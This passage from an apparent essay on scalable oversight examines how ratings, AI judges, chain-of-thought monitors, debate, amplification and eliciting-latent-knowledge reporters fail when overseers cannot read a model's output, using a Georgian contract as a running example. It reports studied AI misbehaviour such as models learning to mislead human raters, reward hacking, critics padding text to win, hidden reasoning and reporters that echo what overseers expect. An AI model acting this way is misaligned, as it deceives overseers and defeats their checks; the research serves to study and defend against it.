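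Adding raters who can't read a language to a group that can makes the group's majority vote less accurate. Suppose 11 raters know Georgian and are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If 90 people who are guessing join them, the majority of all 101 is right only about 82% of the time.

Raters sometimes have no real opinion even about text they can read. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitudes" from survey research for answers that people give without holding a view, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters leaned in particular directions, so their errors didn't cancel out.

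Survey answers shift substantially when people can choose "don't know". An "I can't read this" button would be an easy way to remove guesses by raters who would admit they can't read the text, but it wouldn't remove ratings from people who had confidently misread it.

### When judges share an error

Raters who can't read a text can do worse than guess, because they may judge it by its length or how neatly it is laid out. Raters who can follow the words but not the argument may also be swayed by how fluent and confident it sounds. If many raters rely on the same feature, they make the same mistakes.

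Suppose that the longer of two drafts is the better one in 60% of pairs. A rater who cannot read them can still be right 60% of the time by always picking the longer one. A majority vote of 101 such raters is also right only 60% of the time, because they all vote the same way. Training on their labels lets the model earn a higher score by padding its drafts. Longer drafts then stop being better, and the raters' accuracy falls towards 50%, or below it if the padding includes clauses that nobody agreed to. The raters still agree with each other perfectly, so a developer who checked only for consistency would think they were excellent judges.

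Length and layout also seem to influence people who can read the answers they judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. These people had also said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Among answers to the same prompt, features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length and formatting, were linked to ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of those qualities. But a longer answer may deserve a higher rating because it contains more. Length and quality are also hard to separate in *JudgmentBench* (2026), where annotators picked out better work more reliably by comparing answers than by scoring them against rubrics that experts had written. About 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length, but the better answers also tended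 to be longer.

Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, although the model was no better at either task. These people were short of time but could read the answers. Judges who can't read them would have even less evidence for telling whether a convincing answer is wrong.

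### AI feedback against written principles

A company can replace most of its raters with a model. Staff write principles, such as a rule to prefer the less harmful answer, and a judge model uses them to choose the better answer in each pair. The company then trains the main model on these choices, much as it would on people's. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example.

Only the judge model has to read the answers, which is an advantage if it knows Georgian and the staff don't. If the model can't read them either, a clearly written principle won't help it, and the staff are unlikely to notice.

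Using several judge models helps less than one might expect. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

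effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Their majority was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

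Better models can make more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three, because the weaker models made more mistakes.

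All these judges could read the text. Judges that couldn't read it would have to rely only on surface features, which would probably make their errors even more alike. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. If nobody can read the medium, someone would have to construct such examples with known answers.

### Grading each step

A judge can also grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of giving one overall mark. This method, called process supervision, can reward sound reasoning rather than lucky answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that it could also let developers supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. But shaping the reasoning directly may make it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

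In step-by-step grading, the grader has to understand every step. A grader who can read only 18 of 20 steps can mark the other two as unread, but a single overall grade would not show that they were unread. If the grader scores those two anyway, training rewards steps that only look valid.

One kind of test in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* could help show whether a grader can follow a model's reasoning. In one problem, a muon (a short-lived particle) travels 1,000 metres before it decays, and the model must work out its speed from its average lifetime. Experts listed three ways to solve this, each using particular results from relativity. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of them. If the grader finds none of them in the reasoning, either the grader couldn't follow the text or the model didn't write down how it solved the problem. The experts could also have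 missed a fourth way, although other experts checked their lists.

### Model-written critiques

Confirming a mistake that someone else has pointed out is often easier than finding it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques of them. A model could likewise point to a line in a large program and give an input that makes the program fail.

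The person still has to understand the passage that the critique is about. Leike hopes critiques will let people catch every flaw they could confirm once somebody pointed it out. The purchasing manager could confirm hardly any flaws in a Georgian contract, so the manager would have to take even a perfect critic's word on trust. Leike also thinks it is hard even for a person who can read the material to know when to trust the critic.

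Leike suggests a way to measure whether critiques help. A person or a model adds a subtle flaw to a real answer. Judges then see either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, and some of them also get critiques. This would work for machine code too, because researchers can plant a flaw in the source and compile it, as they did for BinaryAudit. A member of Leike's audience objected that the edit might change the text in a way that lets judges spot the flawed version without understanding it. Requiring judges to identify the flaw is therefore safer, since someone who couldn't read the material might otherwise pass.

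### Training a strong model on weak labels

A developer could accept poor labels and hope that a strong model trained on them still learns the intended behavior. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human judge.

1. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
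3. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then measured how much of the difference between the supervisor and the best achievable result the student had made up:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best achievable − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

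On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when training also reinforced its own confident answers, even where they contradicted the labels. In chess, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% from supervisors closer to their own size. On predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF, they recovered only about 10%. Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer.

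A student can do better than its supervisor because it learned a lot in earlier training, and the labels mainly indicate which part of that knowledge the developer wants it to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically for a small supervisor that specialises in one task and a student with prior knowledge of many. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and attributes the improvement partly to differences in what the supervisor and student have learned. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor must do well on new examples, and its confidence must match its accuracy.

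None of this helps much if the supervisor can't parse the examples. Burns and colleagues trained their supervisors on correct labels, so even the small ones had learned something about reading the task. No published experiment seems to have tested a supervisor that couldn't parse its input. The poor chess results may come closest, but they don't show whether the smallest supervisors failed to read the positions or were just bad at chess.

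If the labels are right 50% of the time regardless of the content, the student can't learn from them what question to answer, so it should recover none of the performance gap. If the supervisor labels by length, the student should learn to measure length. Researchers could test this by encrypting the examples for the supervisor and giving the student the originals.

### Monitoring the chain of thought

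A monitor may not have to be as capable as the model it oversees. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking by reading its reasoning. This assumes that the monitor can read the text and that the text includes what the monitor needs to know.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats these assumptions separately. It argues that people should be able to read the reasoning by default because models first learn to write from human text, though a model could in principle use words in ways that nobody can decode. It gives two reasons to expect relevant reasoning to appear in the text: the argument from necessity, and models' tendency to write out their working even on easier tasks. Neither reason guarantees that the text is complete. A model could write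 down the harmless part of its reasoning and leave out the rest, and a better reader couldn't make up for the omission.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* acknowledges that a monitor that doesn't know French can't monitor reasoning in French, however faithful that reasoning is. The paper's 13 evaluations cover 24 environments. Some change the task, as in the tests with patients' opinions, and others use problems with known solutions, such as the one about the muon. In the rest, the outcome reveals what the model did. For example, if the tests for an impossible coding task pass, the model must have cheated.

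A monitor that couldn't read anything and tossed a coin would get 0.25 on the score that OpenAI later used for Astra. Most of the models OpenAI tested in 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Scores were very low on a test of whether a model sides with the user when judging personal disputes. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability overall.

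The researchers also rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. Some of its chains of thought eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". A low score doesn't show whether the monitor couldn't read the reasoning or the reasoning contained nothing useful.

Two other experiments help show whether, in ordinary cases, the monitor missed evidence in the reasoning or the reasoning lacked it. More capable monitors generally scored higher on the same reasoning, so weaker ones had missed evidence it contained. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, and monitors learned more from the reasoning it wrote before answering than from the answers. This suggests that the original reasoning was incomplete. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading reasoning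 from their own family.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) criticises the way OpenAI scores tests that change the task. Suppose the researchers add a hint to a question with four possible answers. In 100 attempts, the model follows the hint 80 times and guesses the other 20, so it gives the hinted answer 85 times, five of them by luck. Without the hint, it would have given that answer 25 times. The researchers can't tell which answers were lucky, so they assume only that the hint caused at least 60 of the 85. A monitor that flags any 60 of the 85 gets full marks for catching real cases. If those 60 include the five lucky guesses, it has caught only 55 of the 80 answers that followed the hint. A higher score may therefore not mean that the monitor has become better at noticing the hint's influence.

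OpenAI has released part of the suite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used that part to compare two Google models that generate text in different ways, and found them about equally easy to monitor, even though one wrote less reasoning.

### Approval without comprehension

The EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it possible for overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor how it operates. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to "correctly interpret" that output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main deadline for high-risk systems has moved to 2 December 2027, but that the oversight duties are unchanged.

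An overseer can't correctly interpret an output without parsing it. But the article requires the supplier to enable correct interpretation only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't require overseers to prove they understood each output they approved. It is also unclear whether someone who relies on a translation they can't check is interpreting the output correctly.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that if oversight requires a person only to approve or reject, someone who understands nothing can do it. An explanation from the system may not help, since Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. People did better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. An English note beside the Georgian draft might make the manager more willing to sign without improving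 the decision.

An overseer can sometimes supervise work without reading it. Lumbroso supervised AI agents that built a mobile app by testing whether each feature worked, without reading the code. Lumbroso could also question the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but could not verify those reasons. This worked for the app's purpose, but feature tests would be unlikely to reveal a hidden backdoor.

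A stop button has the same weakness as an approval button. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is no use unless the person can tell when to press it. They think overseers can intervene in time only if they know what the system can do, see enough of its actions, and have real control over it.

The table shows where each method, including human approval, depends on somebody being able to read.

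| Method | What somebody must parse | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Raters must parse the answers | Ratings are guesses, or reward length and layout |
| AI feedback against principles | The judge model must parse the answers | Several judges may make the same mistakes, and staff may not notice |
| Step-by-step grading | The grader must parse every step | Training rewards steps that look valid |
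| Model-written critiques | The person must parse the passage criticised | The person has to take the critique on trust |
| Training on weak labels | The supervisor must parse the examples it labels | The student learns nothing useful, or learns the supervisor's shortcut |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | The monitor must parse the reasoning | The monitor does little better than chance, unless actions give the model away |
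| Human approval | The approver must parse the output | Good and bad work are equally likely to get approval |

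## Debate, decomposition and questioning

A rater or monitor has to read everything they judge. In a debate, two models argue about the material and narrow their disagreement to one small point, so the judge may only have to check that point. Two related methods are iterated amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones, and consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model.

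### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Two equally capable models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and both models are trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, training should teach both models to tell the truth.

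The judge doesn't need to hear every argument, because Bob attacks only the weakest claim behind Alice's answer, Alice defends it with further claims, and Bob attacks the weakest of those. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner can't tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

In one of their examples, Alice says there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She then has to say how many are in each half of the range.

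1. Alice claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three.
2. Alice claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second of these.
4. Alice claims that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob disputes the 15.

The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and test one number. For numbers up to about a million, the debate would take 20 rounds instead of four.

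### The check at the end

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both models play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

The judge may need to read very little. In one method analysed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are *s* steps, the judge has to read at most

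log₂(*s*) + 3 bits

The logarithm is the number of bits that must be read to identify the step Bob means. The other three bits are the step's two inputs and its claimed result. For a calculation with about a million steps, the total is 23 bits.

Both proofs assume that the judge can carry out the final check. In the second, the judge must be able to read those 23 bits and know what the disputed step is supposed to do. Irving and colleagues also require that any evidence shown to the judge be genuine. Two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin or can't tell heads from tails.

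The judge doesn't always have to understand the terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a very long proof in advanced mathematics. Both models accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of the models, Alice, denies that the free functor is unique, and a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong. But this judge can parse the sentences around the unknown words. If the four statements were in Georgian, the purchasing manager couldn't tell which was the conclusion. Irving and colleagues expected even the English version to leave readers uneasy, and thought only experiments could show how well people judge such disputes.

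### Amplification and consultancy

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of iterated amplification in which a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model on harder questions. Unlike debate, the method has no opponent. Its key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone.

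Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, with a simple program in place of the person. In one, each of up to 64 items pointed to another item, and the model had to find where a chain of jumps would lead. A question about 20 jumps became two questions about 10 jumps each. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. But the program, not the model, answered the smallest questions, such as where a single jump leads, and its answers were always correct.

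Amplification therefore also depends on reliable answers to the smallest questions. The manager could split "Does the contract renew?" into questions about clauses, then sentences, then words. If the manager can't check what any of the words mean, splitting the question only produces more answers to take on trust.

Splitting an argument among judges can also fail when each judge can read the step it is given. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

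In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions, which is closer than debate to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a comparison for debate and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This even split represents the worst case for training on human ratings, in which people can't tell good answers from bad ones. No opponent points out the weak step in the consultant's argument, so the judge has to find it by asking questions.

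### What the judges lacked

Michael and colleagues asked judges difficult two-choice questions about science-fiction stories the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

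*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with model debaters on the same kind of question. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The judges in both studies lacked facts but could read English, and the genuine quotations gave them some of those facts. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate because the debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. Model judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was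 that the honest debater had picked poor quotations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges, and on most of its nine tasks the judges lacked skill rather than information. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the earlier work. On these, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but letting the judge read the article helped more. On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same material as the debaters, including the images in one task, but was usually a weaker model. Debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone on these tasks.

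More recent experiments have tested judges with weaknesses other than the four shortages, such as a lack of impartiality. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong views about COVID-19 judged claims about it more accurately after debates than after consultancies.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The judges were choosing between two statements, so more than half of the improvement from debate only brought them up to the 50% they would have got by guessing. The debaters had no special source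 to quote from, which may be why the final accuracy was much lower than in Khan and colleagues' study. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge who can already see both the problem and the proposed answer. They tried five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles, and debate helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once there was a critic, treating its objections as testimony. A judge who can't read the material can't check the objections, so it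 has to treat them as testimony too.

All these experiments used debate only to help a judge reach a verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

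The critic also learned to exploit the judge, even though the judge could read the mathematics. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

### A judge who could not see the picture

In all of those experiments, the judge could still parse the material. The closest test is *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), in which models debated questions about images. The debaters could process images, but the judge could process only text. It received each debater's description of the image and their arguments, with no independent evidence of what the image showed.

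The debates covered only questions on which two models disagreed. On their own, the four models answered between 31% and 55% of these questions correctly. The judge was right about 60% of the time after a debate, and between 47% and 60% after a consultancy, depending on the model. So a judge can do better than the models it hears from even when it can't read the material they are discussing.

But each of these debaters argued for the answer it had reached itself, so both descriptions were usually sincere, even when one was mistaken. The judge also had more than four times as many parameters as any of the debaters, so it may have reasoned better from their descriptions than they did. Neither advantage would protect the judge from a debater that consistently described a made-up image. Researchers could test this by telling one debater to do so, with and without letting the judge check one detail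 of the real one.

Older experiments suggest that one such detail could make a large difference. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one real pixel. For example, the honest player might say that a patch is the cat's green eye, and the liar might say it is grass. The honest player then replies that grass would also be green above and below the patch. The dispute eventually comes down to one pixel, which the honest player reveals. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games.

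"AI safety via debate" also reports an automated version with handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the judge had learned to read pixels beforehand, and neither debater could fake one.

### The contract as a debate

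Suppose the furniture company asks Alice and Bob to debate the Georgian draft. They agree on every clause except clause 14. Alice translates it as "The contract is automatically renewed for five years", and Bob as "The contract is not automatically renewed". Alice is telling the truth. The manager can follow both arguments but can't check either against the draft.

A longer debate may not help. In another draft that looked the same to the manager, clause 14 might rule out renewal, which would make Alice the liar. If each model can lie by saying exactly what it would say if its translation were true, the manager hears the same debate about both drafts and can only guess which model is lying. A careless liar might give itself away by translating the same word differently in two clauses, but a capable model could probably avoid that in a single disputed sentence.

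The manager now gets a Georgian–English dictionary and a grammar book from a publisher with no interest in the deal. In Latin letters, clause 14 reads *khelshekruleba avtomaturad ganakhldeba khuti tslit*.

1. Alice asks Bob which word means "not". Bob says it is *khuti*.
2. Alice gives the dictionary page for *khuti*. The manager matches the letters by shape and finds that it means "five".
3. Bob now claims that the ending of the verb, *ganakhldeba*, makes it negative.
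4. Alice gives the page on negation in the grammar book, which says that Georgian puts a separate word, such as *ar*, before the verb. The manager looks for one of the listed words in the sentence and doesn't find any.

The manager only had to match shapes and read English. If the draft had 3,000 words and each look-up took two minutes, looking up every word would take 100 hours, and the manager would still have to work out how the words fit together. The debate took only two look-ups because it showed the manager where in the books to find the information needed.

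*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) provides some experimental support for narrowing disputes in this way. When models worked together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge could verify, the judge's accuracy rose by 12.9% on average.

The books can't settle every dispute. A word may have two meanings that both fit, or the effect of a clause may depend on how Georgian courts interpret it. The manager would then need another trusted source, such as a translated court ruling. The debate also won't reveal a misreading that both models share, because neither would dispute the other's translation. This risk is greater if Alice and Bob are copies of one model.

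Debate works only if the chain of disputes ends in something the judge can read. In a dispute about machine code, the processor's manual can serve as the dictionary. Two models could use it to settle whether the `delivery_charge` function returns 0 or 40 for a given input, but not whether the 40 is in pounds or is points on a patient's risk score. No reference book explains what "watchers" means in o3's reasoning or what the numbers in a model's internal vectors represent. A debate about either would stop where the contract debate did without the books, unless researchers could find the answer by experiment.

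### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can also fail when the judge can read every step. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and Alice may not know where it is either. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the bad one. To the judge, he looks like someone who objects to a sound argument but can't find a flaw in it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it is a counterexample to the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

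The contract debate without the books has almost the opposite problem. Alice can point to the word Bob mistranslated, but the manager can't tell whether she is right.

Doubly-efficient debate is one of two replies theorists have proposed to obfuscated arguments. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, an honest debater needs only moderate computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. This works for questions that a known step-by-step procedure can answer. Bob carries out the procedure, compares each result with Alice's, and points to the first difference. The method doesn't help if Alice's argument follows no procedure that Bob could carry out.

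In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. If he gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only 37%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she can't show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong.

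Bob could cast doubt on a sound argument of 1,000 steps in the same way. The method therefore needs honest debaters to use arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates change slightly. A proof that fails if any one of its steps fails doesn't meet that condition.

Both replies make the honest debater's job easier, but neither helps a judge who can't parse, because the judge still has to settle the last point. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate treat people's judgements as defining what is correct. If a manager without a dictionary guesses that *khuti* means "not", such an analysis would treat the guess as correct, and its guarantee would still hold when the company signed the bad contract. Zhang and colleagues' own method, a form of interactive proof, allows for human mistakes but needs a limit on how often the person gets each check wrong. A manager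 guessing whether *khuti* means "not" or "five" will be wrong about half the time.

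## Trusting a translator the overseer cannot check

Instead of looking up Georgian words in a dictionary, the manager could run the whole draft through a translation model. Suppose clause 14 comes out as "This contract ends after one year unless both parties agree to renew it." The manager can compare that sentence with the agreed terms, but this checks only the English translation, and the company will sign the Georgian text.

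Even a poor translator can help on average. Suppose 1 in 20 drafts contains the five-year renewal, and the translator turns that clause into something harmless half the time but never invents one. Then about 1 in 39 of the drafts that look clean in English contains the renewal. If the translator always hides the clause, the figure is 1 in 20, the same as with no translation. The English reads equally well in both cases, so the manager can't tell how good the translator is.

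Customers who read both languages will eventually expose a bad Georgian translator, and engineers can test a decompiler on programs whose source code they have. But nobody can read a language model's vectors, so nobody can compare them with a tool's English translation to see whether it is accurate.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described how ordinary training could produce a translator that gives the answers people expect. In their example, an AI system operates a high-security building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions whose videos they rate highly.

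Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief tamper with the camera and then take the diamond, so that the video still shows the diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video for the right reason, the predictor must also predict the tampering. In that sense it "knows" about the theft, even though the video doesn't show it.

Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way is to use simple cases in which people are sure of the answer and hope that the reporter stays honest in harder ones, but two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

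- The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and restates it in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe, and reports that.

In the training cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When tampering fools the viewer, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people make some mistakes in the training answers, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it copies those mistakes.

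A contract translator could fail in the same way. Suppose a company trains one on clauses that an expert has translated, and every clause happens to match what the two sides agreed. A model that reads Georgian would score perfectly, and so would a model that ignores the Georgian and paraphrases the page of agreed terms. Their translations would differ only on a clause that departs from those terms, like clause 14.

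### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each idea by looking for any conceivable case in which it would fail. They first tried to find training examples that would separate the two reporters.

A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits one that the viewers never consider. A reporter that simulates the viewers would get the answer wrong, but a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would get it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

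AI assistants could teach people more physics, perhaps with the help of debate or amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that those methods work, but argue that gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network through many small adjustments, may still discover useful facts with much less computation than any process that also explains them to people. People could then keep up only by using far more computation than it took to train the predictor.

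One could instead search directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and have them adopt it. But that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people would predict the videos very well and still could not say whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

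| What training penalises | Why the direct translator should do better | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a definition of each human concept, but no model of how people reason | In a very large predictor, the definitions could be more complex than a model of a person |
| Computing time | It can reuse work the predictor has already done | The training cases may be easy for a simulated person to work out |
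| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it produces the video | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | Like a dictionary, it suits only one language | It can check that it has the expected predictor and talk nonsense to any other |
| Inconsistent answers in related cases | True answers fit together | It can learn to look consistent |

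In the third counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either question would answer "yes" before it is certain whether the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is real or faked. A simulator could still earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the stories that fit the video.

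These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not that it would fail on a real model. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because a method that works on present models might stop working once models can outsmart people, when there would be little time to find another. They also admit that their argument against the consistency penalty is far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

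Five years later, nobody seems to have published a method that handles all the counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach that doesn't require a translation. It tries to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay from cases where it expects the diamond only to appear to stay. An overseer warned of the second kind of case could act without knowing what the thief had done.

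Other researchers now train models to be more honest and forthcoming, and test the results. Taylor reports that most of this work is at an early stage. Many of the experts interviewed thought it could become a central part of oversight with enough effort, but they disagreed about whether the honesty would carry over from training to real use. The reporter in the vault raises a similar question, since its training covers only what people can check.

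### Asking a model about another model's vectors

Several groups have built translators for vectors. Demand for them is likely to grow if recurrent depth or better training lets models do more reasoning without writing it down.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer a question in English when given the question and another model's vectors. To get training examples with known answers, they gave the other model an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and recorded its vectors. A commercial model wrote questions and answers about the instruction's effects, such as the assistant's tone.

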